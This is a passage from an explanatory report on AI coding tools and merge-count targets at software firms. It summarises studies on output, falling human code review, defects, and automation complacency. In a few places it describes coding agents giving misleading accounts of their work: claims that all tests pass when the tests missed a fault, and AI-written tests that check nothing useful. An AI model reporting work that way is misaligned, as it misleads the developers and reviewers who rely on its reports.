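A company could subtract reverts or incidents from an author's count, but a small penalty may not be enough. In the example, subtracting one merge per defect leaves 18.4 for the thorough author and 25.6 for the quick one. The two counts are equal only if the company subtracts 2.5 merges per defect. If it traces only half of the defects to their authors, it has to subtract 5 for each one it traces. A penalty this large might make developers argue over who caused a fault, or avoid difficult code.

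**Professional norms.** Developers may check code because they take pride in it or don't want to let colleagues down. In the example, a thorough check takes the author only 0.15 hours more than it saves, so a developer who would give up 1.25 hours of their own time to avoid shipping a defect will do the check. If a separate team handles every repair, the developer has to be willing to give up five times as much. Norms are probably most effective where authors already lose some time to their own mistakes.

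A merge target can also improve review. A change that waits three days for a reviewer adds nothing to the count until it is merged, so managers have a reason to find out why it is waiting and give reviewers more time. Developers might also split large changes into smaller ones, which raises the count but can help reviewers too. Newman and colleagues list this among the established good practices in code review. Splitting isn't inevitable, since He and colleagues found no sign of it at the company that set out to double its merged changes.

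### More pull requests, but few more releases

Even without a target, counts of coding activity can grow much faster than the amount of software people receive. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. The table gives their estimates of activity after a developer adopts autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

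| Measure | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the commit figure includes agents that work alone, and the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for those agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that such agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases. A release may also contain more changes than it used to, so the gap doesn't mean the additional code was useless.

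Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. At that elasticity, if the two inputs started out equal and had equal weight in production, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise output by only about 26% with human effort unchanged.

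They also found that the number of new applications rose sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose more mildly on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four marketplaces. The data cannot show whether the new applications are worse or people need longer to discover them.

The study did not examine targets or measure how carefully anyone checked the code. It relied mainly on public projects and left out software that companies build for business customers or for their own use, where merge targets are more likely. Its evidence about counts is still relevant to such companies, because a manager who saw pull requests rise to 2.5 times their old level could easily overestimate how much more software customers were getting.

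If review is one of the steps that limit releases, a merge target puts pressure on that step. A company can raise the count of merged changes either by giving reviewers more time or by having them spend less time on each change.

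## What happened when one company set out to double its merged changes?

He et al. studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer emailed its engineers in June 2025 with a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The firm would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

The firm, which the researchers agreed not to name, sells other businesses an online service for supporting their customers. It gave the researchers records of its pull requests and of its developers' AI use. These cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Nobody at the firm took part in the analysis.

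The company paid for commercial AI tools and did not limit how many people used them or how many tokens they consumed, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound rather than a typical result. The target applied to the whole organisation, so it may have put less pressure on each engineer than a personal quota would.

### How the researchers separated AI use from other changes

Comparing the firm's output before and after June 2025 would mix the effect of AI with the effects of other changes, such as new hires or a busy season. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would also mislead, because the earliest users were already far more productive than their colleagues before they started using it.

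He and colleagues instead used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares changes in output rather than levels. Suppose Priya starts using a coding agent in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives 1.18, so the estimated effect of AI is an 18% increase. The method is "staggered" because people start at different times. If Tom starts in January, the researchers compare him with colleagues around January, then combine his result with Priya's.

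The researchers limited this analysis to the 564 developers with at least three active months. According to the tools' logs, 451 of them used AI at some point and 113 never did. The logs missed some use, since 36 of those 113 opened at least one pull request with the firm's label for AI-written changes. Counting these 36 as users increased the estimated effect.

The estimate is right only if, without AI, Priya's output would have followed the same path as her colleagues'. The records give some support for this, because developers' output showed no upward trend before they started using the tools. But if she also began working on Sundays that same September, or stopped trying out her changes before submitting them, the method would count the extra output as an effect of AI.

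The method also cancels out anything that affects everyone equally. If the target led every developer to open 10% more pull requests in July, the gap between Priya and her colleagues would stay the same. The main estimates therefore measure the effect of taking up AI at a firm that had a target, and leave out the effect of the target itself.

### How the firm reached its target

From January to April 2025, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 they opened 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company's target counted merged pull requests and included engineers who produced nothing in a given month. That measure rose 2.31-fold, and the company reached its goal in the tenth of the twelve months. Changes in staff don't explain the rise, since the 246 developers active throughout the study increased their output 2.3-fold.

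Output barely changed when the email went out. In their simplest model, He and colleagues estimate a company-wide rise of about 10% after June 2025, but they find no rise once they account for how much AI each developer had used. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising with further use. When the researchers tracked developers month by month from their first use of AI, output was about 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and about twice its pre-AI level after nine.

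How much of the doubling came from AI depends on what the researchers subtract:

| What the figure covers | Increase |
|---|---|
| Average pull requests per active developer, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09× |
| Predicted change for a developer at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72× |
| The same prediction, after removing changes that everyone shared in each month | 1.46× |

He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate. It comes from a model of this form:

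$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1\,\text{Adopted}_{it} + \beta\,\log(1 + \text{CumAI}_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ opens in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between developers, and $\delta_t$ accounts for effects common to all developers that month. $\text{Adopted}_{it}$ is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, $\text{CumAI}_{i,t-1}$ is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term. Starting to use AI adds 0.11 to the logarithm of output. Accumulated use, with $\beta$ = 0.025, brings the total increase to 0.38 at April 2026 levels, which multiplies output by $e^{0.38}$, or about 1.46.

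This formula's published coefficients imply that a typical user had accumulated about 60,000 AI-written lines by April 2026, and that nearly two-thirds of the gain from accumulation would come from the first 1,000. After that, doubling the number of lines adds less than 2% to output. The month-by-month results suggest that the gain built up more slowly, so the formula may not describe the timing well.

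High output may also explain heavy AI use rather than the reverse, because developers who ship more code build up more AI-written lines. The models improved during the study, too. The researchers tried to estimate the effects of three model releases, but an invented release date in August 2025 appeared to matter as much as the real ones, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from practice and how much from better models.

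Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who have not yet started, give average effects of about 14% and 18%. The comparable average with month effects included is 22%. Neither of the stricter estimates is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the effect, because output rose steeply across the firm in early 2026 and the methods treat this rise as a month effect. They may be right, but something else, such as a deadline only a few months away, could have raised everyone's output in that period.

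A gain of 46% is still large, and close to one at Microsoft, a much bigger company. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), which He and colleagues cite, covers 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who completed roughly 40% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest AI use. The smaller firm's gain also came with much higher spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, measured monthly. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

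AI use raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Senior and staff engineers gained roughly as much as less senior ones, so many of the experienced people a firm relies on for review were producing more code themselves. Managers had the largest proportional gain, about 86%, but they had written little code before.

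### Did developers inflate the count?

Goodhart's law gives reason to suspect that the number of merged changes rose faster than the amount of work done. He and colleagues checked for this inflation in four ways, starting with the timing of the increase. Developers who pad their numbers in response to pressure should do so soon after the announcement, whether or not they use AI. Instead, the increase began when each developer started using AI, and it took about nine months to reach a doubling.

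This is good evidence against a burst of padding in June 2025, but weaker evidence against pressure that grew as the deadline approached. The researchers also say the target prompted people to take up AI, so any change in behaviour it caused in those people could have begun when they started using the tools.

The median length of a pull request rose from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Splitting work into smaller pieces should have had the opposite effect. The increase in length is weaker evidence against splitting than it would have been before coding agents, because an agent may write more lines than a person would for the same job. A developer could split a task in two and still submit pull requests that are each longer than the single one they would have written by hand.

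The increase was not mainly routine upkeep, either. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many overall. Maintenance work, such as tests and documentation, grew at the overall rate. However, the researchers sorted pull requests by their titles and similar labels, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do. None of these categories grew more slowly than the total, so the pull requests that fit none of them probably did. Some of the apparent growth in features and fixes may therefore be work that developers used to give vaguer titles.

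The rise in bug fixes is also ambiguous. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old defects, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI-written code introduced. He and colleagues had no records from the firm's issue tracker that could show how old the defects were.

Longer hours explain part of the gain. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers attribute at most a fifth of the gain to the extra days. The number of active days doesn't measure how long people worked on each one, but the rise in off-hours activity suggests that some people worked longer days.

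He and colleagues present these results as evidence against gaming, not of the added code's value. Their records stop at the merge, so they can't show how much more software customers received. Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub that releases can grow far more slowly than pull requests.

All four checks also miss the change in behaviour that the incentive argument predicts. Suppose Priya starts using a coding agent in September and stops testing its changes before submitting them. She can now submit more pull requests. They are long, they add features that customers asked for, and she finishes them in normal hours. Her output rises only when she starts using AI. The checks would not distinguish her from a colleague who produced the same code and tested all of it.

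### Who reviewed the additional changes?

By April 2026 the firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Output per active developer had doubled, so the number of active developers must have grown by about half. The number of reviewers had also grown by about half, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical pull request was also 74% longer.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and overtook the human share soon after the mandate. Substantive reviews, those with a written comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%.

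Because the total more than tripled, a share can shrink while the number of pull requests it represents grows. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and applies the shares that He and colleagues report.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 | 3.1 |
| With a substantive human review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 |
| With silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 |
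| With no human review | 11 | 99 | 9.0 |
| With an automated review | 19 | 260 | 13.7 |

The multiples are approximate because the researchers measure the growth in volume from January to April 2025 but don't state the starting month for the review shares, which may be different. This matters most for pull requests with no human review, because their number starts so low. If 14% of merged pull requests had lacked a human review in early 2025 instead of 11%, the rise would be sevenfold rather than ninefold. The starting month matters less for written review, which peaked before the mandate at about 48% of merged pull requests. Even from that peak, the number with written review would have risen by about a third.

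People commented on more pull requests than before, but the share of pull requests they commented on nearly halved. The records for individual reviewers are consistent with this. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month, and there were 1.5 times as many reviewers. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. To keep written review at 39% of pull requests, reviewers would have had to comment on about 121 of the 310, nearly twice as many as they did.

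Many of the changes that no colleague reviewed got an automated review. If AI systems reviewed 84% of pull requests and people reviewed 68%, then between 16% and 32% of all pull requests had only an automated review, and at most 16% had no review. He and colleagues did not measure what the AI reviewers missed, or how much less developers learned about each other's code. The review records also leave out developers' checks of their own code.

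The firm avoided a lasting queue largely by sending fewer changes through substantive review. The 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests, measured from the first saved edit, rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. A manager who looked only at the overall figure could conclude that reviewers had caught up, even though substantive review was still slower than before.

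### Why AI-written changes can draw more comments

Some results seem to conflict with this decline. After the mandate, pull requests with the firm's AI label drew about 9% more human comments than others. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge or rejection, and 22% longer overall.

For these figures, He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. The decline in review, by contrast, is a change over time across the whole firm, so reviewers in 2026 could leave more pull requests without a comment than in 2025 and still write slightly more about AI-written ones than about others from the same month.

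The number of review comments can also rise while the share of changes that receive any falls. The researchers' model of individual developers shows more review comments per pull request after the mandate. For example, if reviewers wrote two comments on each of 39 out of every 100 pull requests in 2025, and five on each of 21 in 2026, the total would rise from 78 comments to 105, while the number of pull requests without any would rise from 61 to 79. Reviewers may be choosing the changes that most need attention, which would be sensible when time is limited. But if they overlook a one-line change like the discount-code fix because it seems safe, more comments on other changes won't help the customers whose codes stop working.

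The 20% delay applies only to changes that a person reviewed, because the researchers measure it from the first human review. Reviewers may need longer to understand AI-written code, or these changes could be waiting longer between replies. The comparison group is also unusual by the end of the study, when about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label. The few without it may be small or urgent changes that would have moved quickly anyway, and adjusting for size may not remove that difference.

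### Did more defects reach customers?

The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed essentially flat. He and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence about quality, because the standard for merging may have changed as review became more lenient or automated.

Evidence from after the merge is more useful. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the firm, and it didn't rise when individual developers took up AI. If lenient review had let many more faulty changes through, that share should have risen. The researchers also checked for quick repairs and found that in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. They call this result suggestive because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

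Even with a slightly lower revert share, 3.1 times as many pull requests would leave the firm with well over twice as many reverts as before. The people who respond when something breaks have to handle the extra reverts, and customers may notice them too, even if each change is as safe as it used to be.

All of these measures could miss the discount-code bug. If no customer tries "BLACK FRIDAY" for months, the 14 days will have passed long before anyone notices. If a developer then fixes the bug with a new change instead of a revert, both changes count as successes in the merge rate. The measures would also miss code that works but is hard to maintain, and an outage that the firm ended without reverting a change.

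The revert share might also make the code look better than it is. Developers may have used AI mainly for safer changes, at least in the early months. The number of pull requests also grew, and if many of the additional ones were low-risk, they would lower the revert share without making the risky changes any safer. Developers can also revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code.

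He and his colleagues conclude that there was no "acute quality collapse", and the evidence supports this. If AI-written code had been failing on a large scale soon after release, reverts would very probably have risen faster than pull requests. But their measures could have missed a moderate increase in defects, or one that takes a year to appear.

### Was the target or the volume of code responsible?

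Human review coverage fell as the volume of AI-written code grew after the mandate. The study has no comparison company, and the researchers report the firm-wide changes in review without a causal model, so the figures can't show what would have happened to review at the firm without a target.

The growth in volume could explain much of the decline without any pressure from management. Reviewers with twice as many pull requests and the same hours have to spend less time on each or leave some to others. The target may have added to that volume by leading people to take up AI. It may also have affected review directly, if reviewers approved colleagues' changes quickly to return to their own. Either effect would appear in the records as more silent approvals and fewer reviews.

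The firm also rolled out Claude Code around the date of the mandate, and automated review spread quickly afterwards. Managers may have decided that an AI review was enough for low-risk changes, and they might have done so without the mandate's target. Output also grew fastest in newer repositories. If teams working there had always reviewed less, the share of the firm's changes reviewed by a person would fall even if no team changed its habits.

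One result links the decline to individual developers' use of AI. After they started using it, their silent approvals rose faster than their reviews with comments, even when the researchers adjusted for the date of the mandate. A sudden company-wide response to the email would not produce this pattern by itself. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, that developers who produce more code have less time to review their colleagues' code. But the result doesn't rule out the target's influence, because a target gives developers a reason to put their own code first.

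Evidence from a larger group of companies suggests that AI-written code doesn't always reduce human review. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 software companies that employ over 700,000 people in total. According to UA.News' *Study*, after companies introduced coding agents, pull requests rose by 23%, comments per pull request by 35%, and the share of employees who took part in review by 14%. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review also slowed, from 7.03 days to 10.48.

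These 700 companies added reviewers and accepted longer delays. Comparing them with the firm that He and colleagues studied can't isolate the effect of a target, because their pull requests rose by 23%, while the firm's rose by about 210%. Reviewers can handle the smaller increase far more easily. AI systems also wrote some of the additional comments, and some of the companies may have had targets too.

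He and colleagues propose comparing the firm with similar ones that adopted AI without making throughput an official goal. They mainly want to find out how much of the gain in output was real, but the comparison would also help explain the fall in human review coverage. If coverage fell just as far at firms with the same growth in code but no target, the likely cause would be volume or the arrival of AI reviewers. If it fell much less, the target would be a more likely cause.

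## How does pressure affect whether developers check what an agent claims?

Most of the evidence about developers under pressure is self-reported. Review records can't show whether an author tried out a change before submitting it, or whether a reviewer who approved it without comment had read it. In the early 1990s, psychologists measured this kind of neglect directly in flight simulations, where they could count every failure that a person missed.

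### Supervising a machine while doing other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments in which 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 participants.

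The participants used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges for faults. When it detected one, a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved and press a key.

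The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel. They also said that the computer wasn't completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and catch whatever it missed. Developers are in a similar position if their managers ask for more merged changes and still hold them responsible for each one. The green light resembles an agent's claim that all tests pass, which looks the same whether the code is right or the tests have missed a fault.

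There were 16 faults in every ten minutes. For some participants, the computer caught the same number each time, either 14 or 9. For the others, it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they noticed. After that, people with the steady computer noticed significantly fewer than the others in every ten-minute period. People with the changing one were noticing more than 80% after the first 40 minutes.

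The researchers call this complacency. They had predicted it, reasoning that people who use a machine that behaves consistently decide early how good it is and then stop questioning that judgement. The steady computer's accuracy made no measurable difference. People whose computer missed 7 in every 16 faults were no better at noticing a miss than people whose computer missed 2, although these subgroups were small. Developers may therefore not start checking an agent carefully even after it has failed a few times.

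Workload affected how well people monitored the computer in the 1993 study. When watching the gauges was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the computer's reliability was steady. They were evidently able to check, but they did it badly when other work needed their hands and eyes.

Nobody in these experiments had a quota or feared for a job, so the results are evidence about competing work rather than pressure from a manager. Checking a gauge takes only a glance, while finding out whether an agent's fix breaks an old discount code may take half an hour, which makes the check more tempting to skip. On the other hand, a pull request doesn't disappear after ten seconds, so a busy developer can come back to it. The experiments make it likely that a full workload reduces checking among developers too, but they can't show by how much.

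Less careful supervision doesn't necessarily lead to worse results. Suppose a person catches 40% of the faults a computer misses, however reliable the computer is. If the computer misses 7 of 16 faults, about four go undetected, but if it misses 2, only about one does. A company with better agents could therefore ship fewer defects even if its developers checked no more carefully than before.

Giving less attention to an automated task can also help people with their other tasks. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants did better with the joystick when a computer handled the gauges or the fuel. But when the researchers later asked about small irregularities in the automated task, participants reported only a quarter to a half of them.

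In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor a machine, along with the machine's reliability and consistency and how noticeable the signs of its state are. They use "misuse" for relying on automation too much, and "abuse" for automation of work by designers or managers without due regard for how people will then perform. Abuse can lead to misuse. An AI mandate would count as abuse if managers raised the expected output and left no time for checking, but not simply because they required people to use AI.

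### What reviewers report

Newman, Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill interviewed 24 working programmers about this question. They recruited 17 from two large code repositories, starting with the people who had commented on the most pull requests in the previous six weeks. Most of the other seven had recently posted review comments that showed signs of AI assistance. The interviewees therefore had unusually heavy review loads or used AI for review, so their experience may be worse or more varied than the average developer's.

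The survey sample was broader. The researchers randomly selected 50,000 people who had recently commented on code at the company, and emailed 28,130 of them in July and August 2026. They used answers from 2,590 people, a response rate of 9%, and only 1,806 of those people finished the survey. Random selection doesn't correct for who chooses to reply. Developers who were fed up with reviewing may have been more eager to answer, or they may have been too busy to do so.

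Only 242 to 317 of the 2,590 respondents answered each of this table's comparisons of how review had changed. The researchers split respondents between two questionnaires, put these questions only to people who had worked in the field before AI-assisted coding, and showed each of them only some of the questions. For a share near 42%, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way, not counting any bias from who replied.

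| What reviewers experienced | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% | Yes, more |
| A review less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% | Yes, more |
| An author who could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% | Yes, more |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% | Yes, more |
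| Problems the author should have caught | 31% | 35% | 28% | No |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% | No |
| Comments that the author's changes did not address | 14% | 24% | 31% | Yes, less |

The top two rows are consistent with pressure making people check less. Reviewers feel more hurried than they used to, and they more often finish reviews they consider too shallow. But the published results give each answer separately, so they don't show whether the reviewers who felt more hurried were the same ones who reported doing shallow reviews more often.

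Reviews could also fall short because pull requests are too large. In the same survey, 60% said they see oversized pull requests more often, and 13% said less often. A reviewer who spends an hour on a 900-line change, the same time they used to spend on a 300-line one, may feel that the review was too shallow even if nobody hurried them.

All of these answers rely on respondents' memories of their work before AI-assisted coding, and people who dislike the change may remember the past too kindly. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check a person's answers against the company's records of their reviews. Records from a different company, studied by He and colleagues, did show a change in the same direction. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled there, though a silent approval isn't necessarily a careless one.

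### Pressure from managers and pressure from the queue

The survey question on pressure to review faster doesn't distinguish between sources of pressure, such as a performance review, a waiting colleague, or a backlog of unread pull requests. The interviews are more specific, and several people blamed management.

One developer told Newman and colleagues that leaders "just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes". The developer said that might be long enough to produce the code, but nobody had factored in the time to review it. Another said the company measured speed but didn't seem to measure how many rounds of revision a pull request went through. These are developers' views of what their managers think. The researchers did not report interviews with the managers or documents setting out the company's expectations.

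A third interviewee mentioned a need "to merge 3 PRs [pull requests] a week" as the kind of number that may carry more weight in performance reviews. It isn't clear whether this was a formal quota, how many people it covered, or what happened to anyone who missed it.

A target that looks modest to a manager can put very different amounts of pressure on two teams. Three merges a week is about 13 a month, and developers at the company that He and colleagues studied were already opening about 21 pull requests a month before their target existed. In the earlier example with invented numbers, producing three changes and checking them thoroughly takes six hours, so this requirement would leave plenty of time for checking. A developer on an old and complicated product, where one change can take two days, would find it much harder to meet.

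Other pressure came from colleagues. "People are in a rush," one reviewer said, and "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Interviewees also hurried because they didn't want to hold others up, or because quick approval was normal on their team. A manager's target could cause some of this pressure, since an author who has to merge three changes a week has a reason to press reviewers for approval, but authors were impatient for approvals long before anyone set targets for AI.

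The evidence is broadest for pressure from volume. Every interviewee described struggling to keep up with the number and pace of reviews, and one kept hearing developers ask, "When do I do my own work?" In the survey, 56% said that keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier.

A high volume of code to review can reduce checking by tiring reviewers as well as by leaving them less time. Among respondents, 56% agreed that code review drains them more than before, while 24% disagreed. 53% agreed that they have less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee described being asked to stay in full control of the code and then suddenly having no patience left to read it line by line. A tired reviewer may accept an agent's summary without checking it, even when there is no deadline.

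*The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a different group, 415 software practitioners found through 56 open-source communities. It links raised expectations to AI more directly, but gives less detail about review. One respondent described "a growing expectation to deliver more simply because these tools are available", and added that some non-technical people see AI as a "magic ball" that can solve everything. About 65% of frequent AI users reported exhaustion, but so did about 63% of people who used AI less or not at all. Frequent use therefore doesn't seem to cause the exhaustion, although both groups may face the same raised expectations.

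The effects of management pressure and code volume are hard to separate, partly because a target can increase the volume, as it may have done at the company that He and colleagues studied. Reviewers may then sincerely blame the queue without mentioning the person who set the target. Conversely, an interviewee who blames leaders for the rush may work at a company where the queue would have grown just as long without their pressure.

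To isolate the effect of pressure, researchers could give developers the same number of agent-written changes, plant false claims in some of the agents' reports, and vary only the target or the deadline. They could then count how many false claims each group caught. Newman and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and their survey can't substitute for one.

### Do authors check less than they used to?

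One reviewer's biggest complaint was about authors who don't look at the code they submit. When the reviewer asks these authors why they did something a certain way, they answer that "AI just did this and I left it like that". The reviewer is then the first person to question the agent's choice. 49% of respondents more often meet authors who can't explain a change, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to this reviewer.

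Interviewees thought that some authors trust AI too much, which is a different problem from a lack of time. These authors will skip the check even when they aren't busy, so a lighter workload might not help. Others may know that "BLACK FRIDAY" needs testing but submit the change anyway because they are short of time. The reviewer sees the same unexplained line of code in both cases.

Other answers in the survey, however, suggest that authors have not largely given up checking. If they had, reviewers should have noticed more untested changes and obvious mistakes. But as many respondents said they see poorly tested pull requests less often as said they see them more often. The small rise in problems that the author should have caught could easily be chance, though with so few answers the survey could also have missed a modest increase. Respondents found that authors address their comments more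 reliably than before. They also less often saw the same kinds of mistakes recur across pull requests, and less often felt that authors were wasting their time.

These answers deserve weight because they come from the broader sample. Interviewees complained about repeated mistakes and ignored feedback, but they had heavier review loads, and many worked in a repository with a lot of old code that AI handles poorly. A typical developer at the company may not have seen authors' habits worsen as much as the interviews suggest.

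Still, the testing question was about whether a pull request lacked evidence of adequate testing, and an agent can supply that evidence without the author doing anything. The discount-code change comes with a new test and 212 passing results. A reviewer could reasonably call it well tested, even though nobody tried a code with a space in the middle. Interviewees suggested that AI has increased the number of pull requests that include tests, but some found that AI-written tests could fail to check anything useful.

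Authors can also leave an agent to deal with reviewers' comments. One interviewee described trying to coach an author's agent into making a change properly, and felt the author was taking no responsibility for it. A comment that an agent resolves in two minutes counts as addressed, whether or not the author read it. So the decline in ignored comments is good for the code, but it is weak evidence of how closely authors look at their changes.

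Among reviewers asked, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% that it had made them worse, although 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Of the 1,202 people who answered a question about AI-generated review comments, 89% had checked whether such comments were valid or relevant. This figure doesn't show how often they check, or whether they still check when they are in a hurry.

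### The productivity pressure paradox

Pressure could also affect checking more slowly, by leaving developers no time to learn what the tools get wrong. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers in 27 pairs at a large software company. Each pair shared a team, manager and main programming language and had similar seniority, but one member used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over eight weeks in April and May 2025, the typical frequent user was active on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on 5.5.

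The researchers interviewed the infrequent user first so they could ask the teammate about the same obstacles. One infrequent user had asked an agent to make similar changes to about 15 files, but gave up and made them by hand when the result didn't compile. The teammate had also struggled with prompts at first, but had learned to tell the tool what had been tried and what had failed.

Many interviewees said they didn't have time for this kind of learning. Managers expected more output because the tools were available, and deadlines often tightened as a result. With less time to experiment, developers went back to the methods they knew, so the expected gains didn't appear. Miller and colleagues call this the productivity pressure paradox. One developer described it as a chicken-and-egg problem, because getting better at writing prompts might save time eventually but takes time first.

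Miller and colleagues studied whether people used the tool and how they learned it, but did not measure whether they checked its output. Still, learning to use a tool includes learning where it fails, and the researchers point out that AI helps with some tasks and harms performance on others that look much the same. A developer who has never had time to experiment may see only that all the tests passed, and not think to try an old discount code, because they haven't seen agents overlook a shop's unwritten rules.

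The paired design is good for studying why teammates differ, but it provides weak evidence about the effect of pressure. Both members of a pair had the same manager, so the manager's expectations alone can't explain why one of them used the tool six times as often. On one team, a developer set aside a whole day to learn the tool, while a teammate kept mostly to uses that others had already tried. The evidence for the paradox is what people said about deadlines, and the researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect statistically.

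Encouragement from managers sometimes helped. One developer who had given up on the tool planned to try it again after hearing more about it from management, and others learned by watching colleagues demonstrate it on their team's code. Developers could therefore learn to spot an agent's mistakes if an AI mandate came with time to practise.

Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill worked on both this study and the later one with Newman. All three work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and neither paper names the company where the interviews took place. If it was the same company, the two studies are not independent evidence about how employers pressure developers. The earlier interviews date from 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. They may now take less skill to use, but their mistakes may be harder to notice if the code almost always runs.

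More practice with a tool won't necessarily make people check it more. In the flight simulation, participants with a steady computer had many chances to see it fail, yet they became worse than the others at noticing its failures. They had two other tasks to do and no time set aside to study those failures. A developer who uses an agent all day under a deadline may be in a similar position, gaining experience with the agent but rarely stopping to find out where it was wrong.

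The developers Miller and colleagues interviewed could respond to a deadline by writing the code themselves, which at least meant they understood it. Usage metrics discourage that choice. In Adaptavist's survey, about half of the developers said that, to meet expectations, they use AI more than they need to. If employers also raise output targets, developers may have to keep submitting agent-written code before they have learned which of the agent's claims to doubt.

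## Is human review declining in other companies and in open source?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. Data from thousands of other company teams suggest that reviews now take longer and that teams merge more changes without any review, but the data don't show what share of changes humans review. In open source, people now review a larger share of agent-written changes than they did in mid-2025, but one study suggests that individual reviewers examine these changes less closely as they gain experience.

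### Evidence from Faros and LinearB

Faros and LinearB sell companies software for measuring their developers' work, which gives them access to records from many teams. They also sell remedies for slow or missing review, so they benefit when managers believe that review is slow or missing. Faros offers a system for enforcing company rules on AI-assisted development. LinearB sells an AI reviewer, which Pearson promotes at the end of *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, a post about review bottlenecks.

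In a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. When AI use was high, developers merged 98% more pull requests and review took 91% longer, according to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) applied the same method to 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%, and the median time in review rose by 441.5%. Faros warns against reading precise trends into the differences between the two studies, because their samples are separate.

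The 2026 report also found that merges without any review rose by 31.3%. This is a relative increase, and Faros gives no starting share. Unreviewed merges could have risen from 10 in every 100 to about 13, or from 2 to fewer than 3. Faros also doesn't make clear whether it measured the number of unreviewed merges or their share of all merges. If it measured the number, the share rose by only about 13%, because developers were merging more changes overall.

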